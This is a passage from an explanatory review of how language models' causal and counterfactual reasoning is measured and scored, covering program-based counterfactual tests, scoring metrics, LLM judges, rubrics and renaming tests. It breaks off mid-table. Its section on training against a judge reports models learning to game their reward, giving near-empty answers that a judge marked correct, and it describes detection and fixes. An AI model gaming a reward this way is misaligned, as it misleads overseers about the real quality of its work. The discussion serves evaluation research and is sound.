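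Vashishtha and colleagues report that hiding r lowers the accuracy of leading models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet by 25 to 40%. The drop varies a lot between kinds of program. On while loops, most models without built-in long reasoning scored under 10% with r hidden but could score over 70% with it revealed. On the longer if/else programs, o4-mini scored 90.2% with r hidden, so its drop there can't have been more than 10 points.

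Abduction may not account for the whole drop. A question with r hidden also takes more calculation, and it may have several answers, all of which the model must find, while its twin has only one. A third version stating that r is either 3 or 7 would help separate these effects, because the model would still have to find both outputs but would not have to infer the possible values of r.

The scores are also getting old. The newest models tested date from spring 2025, and there seem to be no published replications and no results for 2026 models, which are much better at programming. The prompts also rule out running the code, though a model with access to a computer could try all seven values of r in an instant.

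### Exact match and partial credit

Vashishtha and colleagues score each answer in two ways. Exact match gives 1 if the model's set is identical to the answer key and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision P, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall R, the share of the right answers that the model found:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the program above, where the key is {0, 3}, some possible responses would score as follows.

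| Response | How a model might get there | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 3} | Finds that r is 3 or 7 | 1 | 1 |
| {0, 2, 3} | Runs the program for every r from 2 to 8 and ignores the first run | 0 | 0.80 |
| {3} | Finds that r could be 3 and overlooks 7 | 0 | 0.67 |
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | Lists every remainder that division by 4 can leave | 0 | 0.67 |

The model that skipped abduction scores 0.80, more than the model that inferred one of the two hidden values correctly. Even the model that read only the last line of the program scores 0.67. Training on F1 would therefore reward listing everything more than an incomplete attempt at abduction. The problem shrinks when there are more possible outputs. One of the printed programs returns a remainder after division by 18, and listing all 18 remainders would score only 0.2 if two were right.

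For training, the researchers used exact match, which gives no reward for any of these shortcuts. But a weak model rarely gets any reward under exact match. Their smallest model initially got 5.3% of the simple if/else questions exactly right. At that rate, a group of 24 sampled answers would contain about one correct answer on average, and for many questions the model would have had none to learn from.

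Exact match can also reward a lucky guess. In the example, the answer is {0} when r is 4, 5 or 8, so a model that always answered 0 would be right for three of the seven values of r. For their maths questions, the researchers checked that changing the hidden value changes the answer, and replaced any question where it didn't. They describe no such check for the programs.

Partial credit would do less harm if it were given for the abduction itself. *ExecVerify* (2026) trains models on a related task, predicting an input that would make a program produce a given output. It runs the program on the predicted input and gives the full reward for any input that produces that output. The same rule could apply to r. A model would earn partial credit for proposing 3 or 7, because either value gives an output of 1 when x is 10, but not for proposing 2.

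*CausalT5k* (2026) instead adds a "conditional" label to the usual valid and invalid, for counterfactuals that the facts don't settle. In the program example, the claim that the output would have been 3 is conditional, because it holds if r was 3 and fails if r was 7. A model that skipped abduction and listed {0, 2, 3} would choose the same label. The claim that the output would have been 2 distinguishes the two methods, because it is invalid but the listing model would again call it conditional. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for models that analyse data, likewise separately records which counterfactual quantities the available information can determine.

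### What training with exact match achieved

Vashishtha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on only simple if/else programs. For SFT, they trained the models to imitate reasoning by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger model that writes at length before answering. For RLVR, they used GRPO with exact match as the reward. The table gives exact-match accuracy with r hidden.

| Model | Simple if/else | Longer if/else | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
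|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, untrained | 5.3% | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 44.4% | 32.0% | 20.7% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B, RLVR | 20.2% | 39.6% | 25.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3B, untrained | 11.8% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen 3B, SFT | 53.2% | 34.7% | 21.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3B, RLVR | 55.2% | 39.3% | 35.9% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
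| Qwen 7B, RLVR | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |
| Qwen 72B, untrained | 20.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 41.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1% | 77.9% | 47.9% | 63.1% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 74.4% |

RLVR did better than SFT at all three model sizes on every kind of program that was absent from training. The 7B model roughly doubled its scores on longer programs and on programs with three hidden numbers, where it matched the untrained 72B model. These results are better evidence of a general skill than the jump on simple if/else programs, which might partly come from practice with that format.

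The researchers are too harsh on SFT, though. They write that SFT helps less, and in most cases even hurts, when the task's structure is new. But in their table, SFT improved accuracy on problems with three hidden numbers at every model size, and nearly tripled it for the 1.5B model. SFT did fail on while loops, where only the 1.5B model improved. The model whose reasoning the SFT models imitated gets 63.1% on while loops, so they evidently didn't learn whatever makes that accuracy possible.

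RLVR's results on while loops are also poor in absolute terms. The 7B model's accuracy more than doubled, but only from 3.3% to 8.1%. The 3B model did slightly better, at 10.5%. If RLVR taught these models a general procedure for counterfactuals, they could rarely apply it to while loops.

Scores on three hidden numbers are harder to interpret. Oddly, o4-mini hardly beats GPT-4o there, though it is far ahead on everything else. The sample prompts for the three unfamiliar kinds of program don't state which values the hidden numbers can take. A thorough solver might consider values outside the range used for the answer key, list extra outputs and fail the exact match. This is only a guess, but the researchers could test it by adding the range to the prompt.

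All the trained models are Qwen models, whose scores can also rise with uninformative rewards, and the study does not control for this.

### From programs to maths stories

The researchers also tested the trained models on school-level word problems with a hidden quantity. In one, catering trays cost $68 each, with a 14% discount and an unstated service fee per tray. The total for 6 trays is $353.88, and the model must work out what the total would have been for 11.

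Solving this by abduction starts with computing the discounted price of 6 trays, which is $350.88. The remaining $3.00 must be the fee, which comes to $0.50 a tray. Eleven trays at $58.98 each then cost $648.78.

Hiding the fee made the problems harder for all eight models tested. GPT-4o fell from 93.1% to 68.6%, Llama 3.3 70B from 95.1% to 82.2%, and the untrained Qwen 7B from 60.4% to 39.0%.

After training only on programs, the RLVR models did better on these problems and the SFT models did worse. *Executable Counterfactuals* shows the trained models' scores only in a chart, but a summary on the website Papernotes gives figures. These may be unreliable, because the summary gets several model names wrong elsewhere. It reports that the 7B model went from 39.0% to 46.3% with RLVR and to 12.9% with SFT, and that the 1.5B model went from 9.0% to 11.0% with RLVR and to 1.5% with SFT. If these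 figures are right, RLVR's gains are modest, and SFT's losses are so large, on problems that need only school arithmetic, that they look more like general damage than a failure to transfer one skill.

But this story doesn't need abduction. Every part of the bill is proportional to the number of trays, so one can multiply the total by 11/6 and get $648.78 without finding the fee. Joe's example doesn't need abduction either, because an extra unit of homework adds 0.4 to his score. He would have got 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, whatever his noise term is.

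Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, show that this kind of shortcut exists for a broad class of problems. Suppose that, for any given x, one can recover the hidden value exactly from the outcome. Then the counterfactual outcome is a function of things already known, namely the observed outcome and the effects of the old and new x. For a straight line with slope $\beta$, it is

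$$y^{\text{CF}} = y + \beta\,(x^{\text{CF}} - x)$$

Miller and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on sequences of numbers produced by lines with hidden noise and a different slope each time. The networks had to estimate the slope from examples and then predict a counterfactual outcome, a calculation in which the hidden noise cancels out. The best networks came close to the lowest possible error. A network without attention layers, which let a model copy information from earlier in a sequence, failed completely.

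Using such a formula is still a valid inference, because it relies on the problem's structure and would work with any names. But it makes a correct answer to a maths story weak evidence that the model worked out the hidden fact. The programs with a remainder step are a stricter test. Several values of r can fit the same output, so r can't be recovered exactly and the formula doesn't apply.

### Does a grade for planning measure abduction?

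To find out how the models reached their answers, Vashishtha and colleagues used o4-mini to grade the written reasoning from 1 to 5 on planning and on execution. Planning meant working backwards from the observed run to r and then forwards with the new input, and execution meant calculating correctly. RLVR models got the highest planning grades on all four kinds of program, while the grades of the SFT models fell sharply on unfamiliar ones. On while loops and on programs with three hidden numbers, RLVR models lost marks mainly for execution. The researchers conclude that RLVR taught a general strategy, but that calculation errors still limit its success.

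One of their results casts doubt on the planning grade. The untrained 7B model got higher planning grades than the untrained 32B model on three of the four kinds of program, yet it was less accurate on all four. The researchers infer that larger models calculate better without being better at abduction. But the 7B model may have been better only at setting out its work in the approved form.

The grading instructions make this more likely, because they penalise a perfectly good way to find r. A solution that opens by trying every value of r, without first using the observed run to narrow them down, can get the lowest grade. In the example above, one could run the program with x = 10 for each r from 2 to 8 and keep the values that return 1. This is abduction, and with seven candidates it may be the safest method. (It is different from listing the outputs for every r and ignoring the first run.)

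Trial and error is even more natural for one of the printed while loops. The program returned 36 with x = 10, and no simple equation gives r, because the loop subtracts 5 on some passes and not on others. Trying r = 8, 9 and 10 produces outputs of 35, 36 and 37, so r is 9. With x = 8, the output would then have been 23. Under the instructions, a model that found r this way could lose marks for planning even though its inference was sound.

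A model could also make the opposite error, announcing that it will infer r from the observed output and then assuming a convenient value. In CounterBench's prompt, the step labeled "abduction" mostly copies out given facts. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of 220 open-ended what-if questions, similarly found that fluent counterfactual stories often hide gaps in the causal chain.

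The o4-mini judge was also given the correct answers, which might have influenced how it graded the plan, and the researchers report no comparison with human graders. However, the correct answers can't have determined the grades on their own, or the 32B model would have scored higher than the 7B one. The planning grade probably reflects both real abduction and the expected way of writing it up, in unknown proportions.

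Accuracy on unfamiliar programs is better evidence, because describing the right plan isn't enough to produce an exact match. The 7B model's score on questions with three hidden numbers rises from 17.9% to 36.3%, so it must have improved at something that produces correct answers. That could be abduction, but it could also be running programs accurately or listing every answer.

The twin questions would help tell these apart. If training raised scores when r was hidden but left them unchanged when r was revealed, getting better at running the program could not explain the gain. The researchers report scores with r revealed only for models they had not trained.

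Another check would be to change only the observed output in a question. In the worked example, an output of 1 leads to the answer {0, 3}. If the output were 0, r would be 2 or 6 and the answer would be {0, 2}. A model that infers r will change its answer to match, however it describes its reasoning, while a model that lists the outputs for every r will answer {0, 2, 3} both times.

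## Scoring written answers: word overlap, rubrics and model judges

A program can easily score a yes/no answer, a number or a set of outputs. Explanations and rewritten stories are harder, because two good ones may share almost no words. The oldest scoring rules for such text compare it with a human-written reference.

### Word overlap: rewriting the end of a story

In *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) gave models a five-sentence story with a new second sentence and asked for a new ending. In one story, Pierre loves Halloween, decides to be a vampire, and gets a black cape and white face paint. If he decides to be a werewolf instead, the cape no longer makes sense. The new ending should fit the changed sentence but otherwise stay as close as possible to the original, because the change doesn't affect everything that follows. The dataset,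 TimeTravel, has nearly 30,000 endings that crowd workers rewrote this way.

Two common scores for such text are BLEU, which counts the runs of up to four words that an answer shares with the reference, and ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words, the answer has $m$ and the reference has $n$, a common version of ROUGE-L is

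$$\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose the reference is "He got a brown sweater and grey face paint." A model that copies the original sentence, "He got a black cape and white face paint," matches six of the nine words and scores 12/18, or 0.67. "He glued fake fur to an old jumper" suits a werewolf much better, but it shares only the word "he" and scores 2/17, or 0.12. The fewer words the human writer changed, the higher a copy of the original scores.

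Qin and colleagues had crowd workers rate endings from 14 models on a three-point scale. The table shows three of the models and the human writers.

| Who wrote the ending | BLEU | Rating for keeping to the plot | Rating for respecting the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, not trained on the task | 1.5 | 1.62 | 2.05 |
| GPT-2, trained to reproduce original endings | 76.6 | 2.60 | 1.66 |
| GPT, trained on human rewrites | 80.1 | 2.69 | 1.46 |
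| People | 65.1 | 2.55 | 2.52 |

The model that had learned to reproduce original endings got a higher BLEU score than people did, without ever training on a human rewrite. The GPT model in the third row had the highest BLEU score of all 14 models and the lowest rating for respecting the change. Qin and colleagues suspect that models like this one copy or paraphrase the original. When a boy called Rob took up the guitar instead of playing soccer, one model changed "tripped over another player during the game" to "tripped over the guitar during the song" and left the rest almost as it was. (The model in the first row never saw the original endings, so its low BLEU score is no sign of poor reasoning.)

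Across 800 endings, BLEU correlated at 0.68 with the ratings for plot and −0.18 with the ratings for respecting the change. For ROUGE-L, the figures were 0.75 and −0.14. BERTScore, which compares a language model's internal representations of the two texts, correlated positively with the ratings for respecting the change, but only at 0.11. The negative correlations are too weak to make overlap a sign of bad reasoning. Overlap measures how well a model preserves the original, which is half the task, but it is almost no help in judging whether the model worked out what the change would affect.

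GPT and GPT-2 are long out of date, so these results no longer reflect what models can do. But the problem with the score remains, and the TimeTravel dataset is still in use, for example in *DTO* (2026), which proposes a new training method for rewriting stories.

### Word associations: e-CARE's explanation score

The e-CARE dataset has multiple-choice questions about causes, along with written explanations of why each cause has its effect. Du, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *e-CARE*, wanted to score a model's explanations without matching them to a reference. They reasoned that a good explanation should make the causal link look stronger. For a cause C, an effect E and an explanation X, their score is

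$$\text{CEQ} = cs(C,E \mid X) - cs(C,E)$$

where $cs$ stands for causal strength. To get the first term, they attach the words of the explanation to either the cause or the effect, whichever gives the higher strength. The strength comes from pairs of words:

$$cs(C,E)=\frac{1}{N_C+N_E}\sum_{w_i\in C,\;w_j\in E} cs(w_i,w_j), \qquad cs(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\text{Count}(w_i,w_j)}{\text{Count}(w_i)\,\text{Count}(w_j)^{0.66}}$$

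Here $N_C$ and $N_E$ are the numbers of words in the cause and the effect, and each count is how often a word or pair occurs in a large collection of text. Dividing by the single-word counts keeps very common words from dominating.

In an example with invented strengths, the cause is "infection", the effect is "fever", and the pair has a strength of 0.4, so $cs(C,E)$ is 0.4/2 = 0.20. The explanation is "bacteria produce toxins", whose three words have strengths of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4 with "fever". Attaching them to the cause gives (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.4)/5 = 0.30. If attaching them to the effect gives less, the explanation scores 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. But "toxins produce bacteria" also scores 0.10, because the formula ignores word order. A correct explanation can score below zero if its words rarely occur with "fever", as might happen with "the brain raises its set point".

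Du, Ding and colleagues print a similar example, in which a doctor had raised the level of lysozyme in a patient with a bacterial infection. GPT-2 explained that a bacterium produces lysozyme to kill bacteria. Lysozyme does kill bacteria, but it's an enzyme that people and other animals make. The explanation scored 0.193, above the 0.144 average for explanations written by people. The formula has no term that lowers the score for a false statement.

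The score correlated at 0.247 with human judgements of whether an explanation was valid. That is better than BLEU (0.032) and ROUGE (0.021), but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the judgements. GPT-2's average result is also unclear, because the paper gives 0.105 in one table and 0.035 in another for what seems to be the same model.

### CLOMO: asking a model about the logic

A language model can process a sentence as a whole, so it may detect that "toxins produce bacteria" reverses cause and effect. *CLOMO* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 in this way to score edited arguments. Each task has an argument and two premises, and only the first premise has a certain logical relation to the argument, such as weakening it. The model being tested has to edit the argument so that only the second premise has this relation. In an example from *On the Eligibility of LLMs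 for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), the edit changes the claim that government policies were fully responsible for a rise in gasoline prices to the claim that they partly led to it.

Let $a$ be the original argument, $a'$ the edited one, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the premises. GPT-4 decides whether the relation holds between a premise and an argument, and $c$ is 1 if it answers yes and 0 if it answers no. The score is

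$$s = c(p_1,a)\,c(p_2,a') - c(p_2,a)\,c(p_2,a')$$

which one can rewrite as

$$s = c(p_2,a')\,\bigl[c(p_1,a)-c(p_2,a)\bigr]$$

The part in square brackets depends only on texts that the test-writers supplied. If GPT-4 judges those texts correctly, the bracket is 1, and the score depends only on whether the second premise has the right relation to the edited argument. The formula doesn't check whether the first premise has lost that relation, which the task requires, or whether the edited argument resembles the original. A model could get full marks by replacing the argument with an unrelated one that suits the second premise.

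Huang and colleagues compared the score with expert judgements of 50 arguments that GPT-4 had edited. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two graders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.68 between the experts and 0.44 between the experts and the score. If good and bad verdicts were equally common, that would mean agreement on 84% and 72% of the arguments.

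Human experts scored 0.58 on the task, lower than both GPT-4o (0.68) and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on 600 examples (0.595). Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the trained models are still far behind people. If they're right, the score isn't a good measure of the difference.

### CausalPitfalls: marking answers with a rubric

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item is worth. CausalPitfalls, a benchmark by Du, Chen and colleagues, uses rubrics to score answers about data. It has 15 challenges in six areas: confounding, interventions, counterfactuals, effects that pass through intermediate variables, discovering causal structure, and applying results to new populations. Each challenge has five simulated datasets, with over 500 cases each, and five questions of increasing difficulty.

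One challenge is about Simpson's paradox, the kind of reversal seen in the hospital table. In the example, a drug appears to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. An answer gets full credit if it identifies age as a confounder, gives the correct relationship within each age group, and states that the overall result is misleading. An answer that mentions the discrepancy but doesn't adjust for age properly gets partial credit, and one that relies only on the overall figures gets none. This improves on yes/no scoring because a model can't get full marks just by recalling whether drugs like this one usually help.

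GPT-4o marks the answers, and the score is the percentage of available points earned. The researchers tested ten models with direct prompting, where the model reads the raw data and answers, and with code-assisted prompting, where it first writes a program to analyse the data and then interprets the results.

| Model | All challenges, direct | All challenges, with code | Confounding, direct | Confounding, with code |
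|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.4% | 7.7% | 17.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 37.3% | 17.3% | 47.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 29.4% | 18.7% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek | 32.4% | 36.1% | 25.9% | 38.6% |
| o4-mini | 40.7% | 43.0% | 41.4% | 62.0% |

Code helped the stronger models most on confounding, where they would otherwise have had to tally hundreds of rows without a calculator. But with code, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 57.7% to 50.0% on intermediate variables and from 37.0% to 26.7% on causal structure. Some smaller models wrote programs that often failed to run. No model scored above 19% on counterfactuals, with or without code. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

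The scores depend heavily on hints. The easiest question about Simpson's paradox names the confounder and asks whether the paradox is present, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Across all the challenges, o4-mini's score fell from 60.7% on the easiest questions to 17.8% on the hardest with direct prompting, and from 56.7% to 32.8% with code. Du, Chen and colleagues take this to mean that models have trouble spotting pitfalls on their own. That is probably part of the reason, but the easy questions also reveal what the rubric rewards. A model that adjusted for age without being told to, and reported only the correct effect, would lose points for not mentioning that the overall figures were misleading.

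A model could also earn points by always warning that the overall figures are misleading, because all five datasets in this challenge contain Simpson's paradox. Models may already bring up the paradox too readily. When the researchers gave them real data on research funding in the Netherlands, every model they tested either blamed bias against women or raised Simpson's paradox, although a careful analysis supported neither. If the benchmark also included datasets without the paradox, models that always gave the warning would lose points.

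To check the judge, three doctoral students in statistics marked 150 of the answers. On average, their marks differed from GPT-4o's by 0.11 of the maximum score. Du, Chen and colleagues call this close agreement, but the ten models average only 23% on these questions with direct prompting, so a judge that gave every answer zero might have differed from the students by about 0.23. The average difference also doesn't show whether GPT-4o marked too strictly or too generously. If the score becomes a reward, a model in training can exploit marks that are too generous.

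### What happens when a model trains against its judge

Du, Chen and colleagues hope that their benchmark will guide training. Good agreement on ordinary answers wouldn't guarantee that the judge remained reliable, because training changes the answers that it has to mark. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score J as

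$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a liking for long answers, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Training makes answers with a high J more common, whichever term made it high. In reward hacking, as the paper defines it, training raises B while the real quality stays the same or falls.

In an extreme case reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions with known answers, using the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to judge whether each response matched the answer. The responses shrank to a few words that announced a solution without giving one, but the judge kept marking them correct.

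The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten empty responses, which were either generic opening phrases or just a punctuation mark or a space. The questions came from five datasets covering mathematics and general reasoning. The table's last column gives the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one dataset.

| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty responses accepted, average | Empty responses accepted, worst case |
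|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a judge | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, also trained to reject empty responses | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The 72B model agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty responses. The researchers measured agreement on ordinary attempts to answer the questions, which are rarely empty, so this flaw would have little effect on the agreement score. In training, one accidental empty response that earns a full reward can be enough for a model to start learning to give empty responses.

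To fix this, Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence from each of 20,000 model-written solutions and labelled it as a wrong answer. They trained new judges on these sentences together with 160,000 ordinary examples. The training data didn't include the ten test responses, so the judges had learned something more general than a list of phrases to reject. Training on the ordinary examples alone had already cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the extra examples mainly improved the worst case.

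Other remedies were less reliable. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut the 72B model's acceptance rate from 78.7% to 2.8% on one mathematics dataset, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning. This remedy would also be hard to use for causal explanations, because the judge needs the question to assess them. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72B model's average acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's to 40.4%.

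None of this directly tests a judge with a causal rubric. A rubric lists specific requirements, so an empty phrase may well earn nothing. A more likely problem is a false claim to have adjusted for all confounders. Zhao and colleagues note that phrases late in a response, such as those about checking one's own work, might also influence judges, but they didn't test this.

A rubric written by a model can also omit an essential requirement, and a response can then violate that requirement without losing any reward (*RubricArmor*, 2026). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a concern that gains on a rubric may disappear when a stronger model marks the responses.

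*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second judge to look for this during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from a different family scores the same responses as the training judge. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge's weaknesses. A constant bias in either judge couldn't produce that pattern. However, the method would miss a weakness that both judges share, and models from several families gave credit to Zhao and colleagues' empty responses.

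### A research plan that a program can check

Another option is for the model to set out its reasoning in a form that a program can mark. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) does this with 174 questions about 139 datasets, taken from political science papers and three textbooks. The model gets a causal question, the data and a description of the variables. It has to fill in a structured plan for how the data can reveal the effect ("identification") and calculate an estimate of that effect ("estimation"). The benchmark scores the two separately.

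All but one of the questions call for one of four research designs:

- Conditional exogeneity means adjusting for measured confounders, as with severity in the hospital example.
- Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated group.
- Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a threshold that determines who gets the treatment, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost an election.
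- An instrumental variable affects the outcome only by changing who gets the treatment. For example, a random mailing that encourages people to vote can help show whether voting once makes people more likely to vote again.

The program checks the design, the type of effect, the treatment, the outcome, the control variables and any details specific to the design. A set of controls S passes if

$$S_{\min}\subseteq S \quad\text{and}\quad S\cap B=\varnothing$$

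where $S_{\min}$ is the smallest set that makes the comparison valid and $B$ contains variables that would bias it. In the hospital example, $S_{\min}$ is severity, and B would include anything that the treatment affects, such as length of stay. A plan is fully correct only if every part passes.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3, which could run code, chose the right design for 81.0% of the questions, but only 37.9% of its plans were fully correct.

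| Design | Fully correct plan | Right design | Median error of estimate | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 60% | 94% | 10% | 67 |
| Instrumental variable | 36% | 86% | 50% | 22 |
| Conditional exogeneity | 30% | 40% | 4% | 40 |
| Regression discontinuity | 11% | 95% | 21% | 44 |

Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the model struggles mainly with the details of research design, but some of those details are only terminology. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, the model chose the right design but called the result a "local" average treatment effect, as many researchers do, when the answer key had "conditional". If the program accepted both terms, up to 54% of all the plans could be scored as fully correct.

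More seriously, the model left out necessary controls in 42 plans. In 24 questions about home visits to young children, it treated the data as a randomised trial and adjusted for nothing, although the description listed 25 characteristics of the children and their families and didn't mention randomisation. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question misled it, which would mean the model was responding to a surface cue in the wording. The model may also have recognised the study. The original programme was a randomised trial, and a researcher later removed some of the treated children from the data to create confounding.

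Of the 174 estimates, 145 fell within the 95% confidence interval of the reference answer, but only 66 plans were fully correct. So at least 79 acceptable estimates came with plans the program had rejected, and all of them would have earned a reward that depended only on the estimate. On the conditional exogeneity questions, the model usually chose the wrong design, yet its median error was only 4%. Adjusting for confounders probably made little difference in many of those datasets, much as it makes none in the hospital example when doctors assign the treatment by coin toss.

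A generic phrase can't earn marks here, because the program compares the fields with an answer key. But the key has only one plan for each question, so a different plan that an expert would defend can be marked wrong. The program also can't check why the model chose its controls, so a model that listed every variable measured before the treatment would often pass without working out which ones were confounders. Since the questions come from published studies and textbooks, a model might also have memorized the design from the original source.

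## Tests that replace the words and keep the causal structure

A program can check a research plan without revealing whether the model worked it out or recognised the study. Renaming tests address this by replacing the words in the question that a model might recognise, while keeping the scoring rule and everything that determines the answer. They then measure whether the score falls.

### What a drop can show

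Let $q$ be a question and $T(q)$ the same question with new names for its variables. If a solver $R$ uses only the causal graph, the numbers and the query, which are the same in both versions, then

$$R(q) = R(T(q))$$

*Caliper* builds its test on this equation. It measures departures from the equation as a gap, defined as accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the renamed ones.

In the hospital example, the recaller has to guess when the question uses "X1" and "X2", while the adjuster does the same calculation as before. The comparer also has no gap, because it still subtracts one raw recovery rate from the other, even though that method is invalid. A gap is therefore evidence of reliance on names, but the lack of one isn't evidence of causal inference.

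A gap of zero can also hide changes that cancel out. If renaming makes 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, it affects 100 answers without changing the score. The gap can also be zero because the model was already scoring at chance before the renaming.

The argument also requires that renaming remove no information needed for the answer. The hospital table doesn't meet this condition if severity is renamed "X3". Severity precedes the treatment, so adjusting for it is correct and the effect is +0.15. But if X3 were a complication that the treatment can cause, and nothing confounded the comparison, adjusting would be a mistake and the effect would be the raw difference, −0.18. The numbers fit both cases. Readers can infer the causal direction from the word "severity", so the renamed question has no definite answer unless it states that direction in some other way.

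In *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026), models judged the direction of causal links more accurately when the variables had their real names than when the names were anonymous or shuffled among the variables. Part of this advantage may have come from the models' familiarity with the benchmarks.

### Corr2Cause

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a dataset, Corr2Cause, that meets the condition because its variables never had meaningful names. Each question describes a system of two to six variables, called A, B, C and so on, with no other variables. It lists which are correlated and which are independent, then gives a claim, such as "A directly causes C." The claim is valid if it is true in every causal graph that fits the stated facts.

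For example, suppose A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. If C were a link in a chain between A and B, or their common cause, A and B would be correlated. So C must be their common effect, A → C ← B, and the claim that A directly causes C is valid. If a question has only two correlated variables, A and B, either could cause the other, so the claim that A directly causes B is invalid.

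Only about 15% of the claims in the test set are valid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would be right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score for valid claims, which is zero for such a model. GPT-4 scored 29.1, and the best of the 17 models they tested without training on the task scored 33.4, so none did much better than the 26.4 a model would get by always answering "valid".

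The researchers then trained models on more than 200,000 questions with their answers. Scores on the ordinary test set rose as high as 94.7. To find out what the models had learned, they altered the test questions in two ways. One version paraphrases the claim, for example by replacing "directly causes" with "directly affects". The other renames the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A, B and C become Z, Y and X.

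| Trained model | Original F1 | Paraphrased | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.9 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

GPT2-Large dropped the most after renaming, by 62 points, to only slightly above the score for always answering "valid". None of the alterations changes the correct answer or removes a fact, so these drops are strong evidence that the trained models relied on wording.

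The dataset contains wording cues. Jin and colleagues found that phrases such as "a cause for" and "for D but" are more common in invalid claims. Both come from the template for indirect causes, as in "B is a cause for D, but not a direct one." The RoBERTa model accepted every valid claim of this type before renaming, but only 18% afterwards. It may have relied on the phrase as a sign of an invalid claim once the letters were unfamiliar.

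Alphabetical order may also have been a cue. To avoid cycles, the researchers allowed arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If the letters follow that order, the cause comes before the effect in the alphabet in every valid causal claim, as in "A directly causes C". Reversing the alphabet turns this into "Z directly causes X", which a model that had learned the order would reject. Assigning the letters at random would show how much of the drop comes from the order alone.

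Later models do much better without training on the task. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave reasoning models a prompt that outlined a standard algorithm for inferring a causal graph from correlations and independences. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6. When each stage of the algorithm had its own prompt, the scores rose to 83.8 and 79.8.

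Wording cues probably don't explain these scores, because a model has to see many labelled examples to learn that "a cause for" tends to appear in invalid claims. The dataset has been public since 2023, however, so the models may have seen some of it. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar report results only for the original wording, although the altered test sets are also public, so we don't know how these models would do after renaming.

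### Caliper's procedure and results

*Caliper*, which Zhenyu Yu and Shuigeng Zhou published in June 2026, applies renaming to questions with meaningful names. They drew 1,500 questions from CLadder's commonsense stories, 500 for each of Pearl's levels. CLadder lists the variable names in each question, so a program could replace each name, along with its plural and similar forms, with a placeholder such as X1. CRASS and e-CARE have no such lists, so the program replaced every noun in their questions.

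Five of the 14 models had 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, and the other nine had 70 billion or more. The researchers prompted the models to give the answer first. On CLadder, they scored only the probabilities that the first word would be "yes" or "no".

| Test | Models | Original | Renamed | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, intervention | Small | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
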